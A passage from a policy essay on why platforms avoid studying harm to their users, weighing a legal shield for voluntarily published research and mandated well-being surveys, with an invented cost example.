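None of these rules gives a company a reason to look for harm. With damages as large as those in the Meta verdicts, the hypothetical company did best by not studying its users' moods at all. Even a perfectly enforced disclosure duty wouldn't change that, because it only stops the company from hiding what it finds.

European researchers can run into this problem too, because the EU regulation lets a company turn down a data request if the data doesn't exist. The EU partly remedies this by requiring the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and publish reports on what they find. But the platforms have considerable freedom in how they assess those risks, and a company can write a long report without running any randomised comparisons.

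Another approach is to make publishing less risky for companies. US federal courts already refuse to treat repairs made after an accident as proof of negligence, partly so that fear of lawsuits doesn't discourage repairs. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using voluntarily published research to prove that a company was at fault. In the invented example, the study would be worth doing only if the rule cut the damage to the company from publishing a finding of harm from 100 to below 60. The rule wouldn't reduce bad press, so if bad press made up more than 60 of the original 100, the study still wouldn't be worth doing.

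The rule would deprive people who had been harmed of what might be their best evidence. Companies could also abuse it by publishing a mild version of a damaging study and then claiming protection for the whole subject. A narrower rule would cover only the published paper and its data, and only if the company had registered the study beforehand and released all the planned results on time. The court could still obtain internal emails about the findings and any study the company had kept secret. This would reward openness without giving immunity to a company that knew about a danger and did nothing.

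Lawmakers could also require companies to measure well-being directly. For example, a company running an experiment on more than a million people might have to give a short well-being survey to a random sample of each group and publish the averages. Many people would ignore the survey, so the answers would be imperfect, and the company would have to survey a great many people to detect small effects. But it could no longer avoid bad news by not asking, and its competitors would face the same requirement.
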